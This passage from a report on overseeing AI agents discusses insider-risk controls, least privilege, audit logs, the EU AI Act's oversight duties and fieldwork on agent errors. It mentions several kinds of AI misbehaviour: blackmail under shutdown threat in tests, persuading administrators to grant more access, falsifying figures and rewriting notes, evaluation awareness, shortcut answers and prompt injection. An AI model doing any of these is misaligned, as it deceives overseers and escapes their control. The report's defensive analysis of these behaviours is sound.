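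The second question is the easiest to test now. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones, as Wentworth predicted. In their project's first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. That is mildly reassuring, because the disaster Wentworth describes requires experts to accept bad work, but these papers were evidently bad enough to recognise. A harder test would mix sound alignment proposals with polished ones that were written in good faith but contain a known fatal flaw, and count how many of each the experts approve. If they approved both equally often, a guarantee that the AI wasn't scheming would be of little use to them.

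## How do organisations combine trust and suspicion in practice?

An organisation can combine trust and suspicion by building suspicion into permissions and records, so that the agent can't do certain things or hide what it has done, while staff explain tasks to it and correct its drafts as they would with a colleague. Some organisations already work roughly this way. The evidence comes mostly from essays, companies' accounts of themselves and one piece of fieldwork, and none of it measures whether the mixture catches more failures than a simpler arrangement.

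### Models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should guard against today's AI models as they do against powerful employees. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, as they can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code. A company that gives a model sensitive data is still responsible for what happens, whatever the supplier has promised.

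Nadella recommends this because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, not because models "are necessarily malicious". That reason covers more risks than the suspect stance does. A ledger that the budget agent can't edit is safe from that agent whether it makes mistakes, has been tricked by an outsider or has aims of its own, so the company doesn't have to work out which.

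Nadella's central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The model works out what to do, and ordinary software outside the model controls whether it can do it. If the budget agent tries to change a ledger entry, the permission system blocks the change because the agent's account is read-only. The agent can't argue its way past the block, because the software checks only the account. Nadella traces the idea to a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

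He lists seven rules. The last column of the table applies them to the budget agent.

| Rule | What Nadella asks for | In the budget example |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model verifies its own work | A person or a different model checks the draft |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | A log outside the agent's reach records each email and ledger query |
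| Verifiability | The company keeps testing the whole system, including failures and attacks | Testers see what the agent does when a team lead never replies |
| Independent controls | The company itself decides what a model can access and do | The company can withdraw the agent's email account at any time |
| Independent auditability | No single model controls both the system's behaviour and the evidence about it | The auditor works from the ledger and not from the agent's notes |
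| Containment | The company assumes that the model is compromised, and an authorised person can stop it mid-task | The manager can halt the agent halfway through its emails |
| Incident disclosure | The company promptly tells those affected, and shares what went wrong with the industry | Other departments learn which figures to recheck |

Nadella also wants to be able to read a model's reasoning, but he doesn't want companies to depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make what a model writes reliably reflect its actual reasoning. Using models to check each other is also useful, though a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

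Separating intelligence from authority has a limit that the essay doesn't discuss. Permissions distinguish allowed actions from forbidden ones, but the agent has to be allowed to fill in the spreadsheet, and entering a contractor line that is $40,000 too low breaks no access rule. Somebody still has to notice the error, and the seven rules don't specify who should check or how much time they get.

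### Microsoft's interest

The advice also helps Microsoft sell its products. Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale on May 1 at $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year for a company with 10,000 licences. The software keeps a register of a company's agents and controls what they can access. When Microsoft announced the price and release date in March, it warned that agents could become "double agents" and extended its existing Insider Risk Management software to cover them.

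A commercial motive doesn't make the advice wrong, and companies limited employees' access long before they had AI agents. Under the rules, companies should not let one model control both the work and the evidence about it, but the rules don't cover one supplier controlling both, an omission that is convenient for Microsoft. A company that runs Microsoft's agents on Microsoft's cloud and monitors them with Agent 365 depends on Microsoft for the work and the evidence. The problem is smaller for customers who use Agent 365 to manage other companies' agents.

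### How far does the comparison with employees hold?

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares AI with human insiders in detail. Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer is an AI researcher. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also works for AI. They divide protection into checks before an organisation trusts someone, checks after it grants access, and foundations such as governance and culture.

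Companies can vet AI agents as well as people, but the checks differ. They can't check an agent's passport or school record, but they can test the model, ask about its training data and read its model card, a document describing what the model is for and how it scored in evaluations. Martin and Mercer think an organisation with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day, much faster than it could assess a person. However, a good result is less reassuring if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Martin and Mercer also warn that companies may vet an upgrade less closely than the model it replaces.

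Least privilege, which means giving each worker only the access the job requires, probably carries over best to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the worker's motives. It needs maintenance, because employees collect access as they move between jobs and nobody cancels their old rights. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system could instead gain access by persuading a systems manager that it can't finish its tasks without more. This would get around Nadella's separation, because the software enforces permissions set by a person, who might be persuaded to change them.

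Continuing checks make sense for AI agents as well as for people. Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so vetting at hiring alone would have missed them. An agent can also change after it starts work, for example because its supplier updates the model or because well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions.

The comparison is weaker when a company runs many copies of one model. Suppose it employs 100 payment clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. It should expect one flawed clerk, and the chance that all 100 are flawed is practically zero. With 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every copy is flawed. Copies also make poor reviewers of each other. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of faults together miss 9%, whereas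 two copies with the same catch rate and identical blind spots miss 30%.

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's output. This should help, although models trained on much the same text may still share some faults. Copies of a single model do have one advantage, since a company that finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them.

Of the controls companies use on employees, sanctions carry over worst to AI agents. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action, and it does protect the company from further harm. But fear of losing a salary, a reputation or their freedom may also keep an employee from stealing, and an agent has none of these to lose. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether an AI could be accountable in any meaningful sense, and they instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate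 it. They also thought an AI unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner was about to switch it off. Anthropic's blackmail tests make that less certain, because the threat of a shutdown prompted the misbehaviour in those tests.

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, even for humans. Comparing agents with employees is still a good source of ideas, but a practice's long use with employees is weak evidence that it will work on agents.

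### Digital employees at a bank

The American bank BNY describes its agents in far friendlier terms. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a case study from May 2026, says the bank has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with a login, an avatar, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews the output. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that they also get performance reviews. In February, InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported that BNY had 134 of them and about 48,100 human staff.

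BNY calls its AI agents "digital employees", which suggests a partner stance, but it is cautious about what they are permitted to do. Its first digital employee for payments had one narrow job. It read the address on a cross-border payment, worked out, for example, whether "York" was in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checked the country code and passed the corrected payment to a human reviewer. The bank kept the job small to make the agent easier to trust and audit. Each agent works within a narrow team so that it doesn't see too much information, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. The proposal for each agent goes through 16 steps of review before the agent starts work.

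Microsoft reports that payment validations at BNY now take under 30 seconds instead of five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. BNY is a Microsoft customer, though, and the case study doesn't report how many of the agents' errors the reviewers caught or missed. If the 30 seconds include the human review, the reviewer has very little time to notice that a payment is going to the wrong city called York.

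The case study also describes reviewers who sent back some of the payments agent's responses that weren't wrong, because they were used to the old way of working. The team handled this as it would a new hire, through coaching, recalibration and retraining. Fewer false alarms would save time, but if reviewers simply learn to object less often, they will miss more real errors. BNY's managers watch a dashboard that includes approval outcomes, and a rising approval rate could mean either a better agent or less careful reviewers. Planting a few known errors would help managers tell the difference.

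BNY is also the kind of company where the colleague label may do harm, because Wiles and colleagues found weaker review only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. BNY could drop the avatars but keep the supervisors, narrow jobs and scorecards.

### Agents that ask first

Anthropic, which sells agents, combines permissions with training. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) divides an agent into four parts, each of which is a possible point of oversight: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Because users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests, Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent does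 anything.

Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask when only the user can settle a question. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. A budget agent with this habit might ask whether "committed spending" includes contractors who haven't signed yet. Neither a permission system nor a ledger could detect that ambiguity. The check-in figures don't show whether Claude asks the right questions, and an agent that confidently misreads an instruction won't ask at all.

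Anthropic therefore counts the model's good behaviour as one layer of protection, whereas Nadella sets alignment aside and starts with containment. The two approaches are compatible, because an agent can prevent misunderstandings by asking questions, and outside limits still hold if it never asks. Anthropic warns that its safeguards can't guarantee protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. It also asks customers to choose an agent's tools, data and permissions carefully.

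### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, which include those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar control.

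Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept too much of a system's output. It contains no matching warning against rejecting good work, and it doesn't prescribe treating the system as a partner or a suspect.

Awareness may be too modest a goal. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the duty falls mainly on providers, is hard to enforce and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's psychology review supports this criticism, finding that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. Even if a provider includes an excellent warning, an employer could give each reviewer too many cases to read. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training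 and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time for review.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under the law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The rule changes who checks instead of only reminding people to be careful.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, they will start on August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. An agent that drafts a department's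 budget probably won't count as high-risk. In finance, brokerage regulators want agents' decisions recorded, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026).

### Responsible without the means to supervise

A legal duty or a stop button achieves little if the overseer can't tell when to intervene. Passi and Singh (2026) make this argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society based on interviews and fieldwork. At one site, a computational biology laboratory, scientists tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks, then studied the outputs, logs and failures.

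Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing its steps and assumptions as well as its result. *Control* means setting limits on its tools, data and actions. *Intervention* means stepping in soon enough to make a difference, and it depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation.

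One of the laboratory's tasks shows why observation matters. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The scientists found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer. The same method could have given a badly wrong result on another batch of flies.

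Checking everything isn't practical either. In an earlier study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. One of the laboratory's scientists, whom they call Ryo, used a quicker check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for two opposite waves. If they were missing, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the check could miss some errors. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1, and an agent that confused them could shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

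Companies nevertheless tend to present the user as the safeguard. OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent in 2025 that they were "always in control". Passi and Singh warn that such users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They base this warning on their analysis of how companies design and deploy agents, and don't count how often users take the blame. The laboratory's scientists also evaluated agents for a living, so an office manager with other work to do would probably find oversight harder.

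A serious objection to arguing about stances at all is that they make little difference when the overseer lacks time, access or authority. A budget manager with ten minutes and no access to the ledger will miss the altered notes whether she trusts the agent or suspects it. Even if she finds the error, the budget will go through if she has no authority to hold it back. Telling her to be more suspicious would mainly make her more anxious.

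But time, visibility and authority aren't enough. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied could see, test and change the code, and they still missed most of the silent defects. An overseer's expectations can affect how she uses the means she has. It still makes sense to provide those means first. Passi and Singh advise organisations that deploy agents to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest its output. They also recommend treating review as part of the job, giving people time for it, and making access to logs and independent assessment a condition of adopting a system.

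### The budget agent with three kinds of protection

The following example shows how a company could combine these ideas for its budget agent. The design is untested, and all the numbers are invented.

| Protection | How it works | Failures it mainly addresses | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The agent can read the ledger but not change it, can email only the team leads, and can't make payments or edit its log | Harmful actions, whether the agent chose them or an outsider tricked it | Tell whether a permitted figure is right |
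| Routine review | The manager agrees the plan with the agent, then compares the draft with the ledger, last year's invoices and her own estimate | Honest errors, misread instructions and misleading prices | Reliably expose a careful false report |
| Separate audit | An auditor compares the agent's claims with records it can't edit, and tests it with planted problems | Corner-cutting and concealment | Know what the manager meant by her instructions |

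The manager can treat the agent as a partner during the routine review. When the agent proposes to count only signed contracts as committed spending, she corrects it before it starts. She finds the formula that missed two contractors by comparing the total with the ledger, and the supplier's misleading price by checking an old invoice. The auditor discovers that a team lead never replied, because the confirmation cited in the memo isn't in the mailbox. If the agent lowered the contractor figure for its own purposes and rewrote its notes to match, the ledger and the log would still contain the original information.

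For this to work, the manager needs enough time, access to the ledger and the authority to withhold approval. Suppose the company has 400 departments and gives each manager 40 minutes for routine review, at $60 an hour. The reviews then cost $16,000, and a shared two-day audit at $1,600 adds a tenth to that. The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and should run any automated checks with a different model from the one being tested.

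A poor forecasting method could still go undetected, because it breaks no permission and involves no false report. Because the departments share a model, one such weakness could affect all 400 budgets, a total of $16 million at $40,000 each. Yet each manager who noticed a shortfall might correct her own line and not pursue it further. The company would need to send every correction to the auditor, who could see that 30 departments had fixed the same mistake and warn the other 370.
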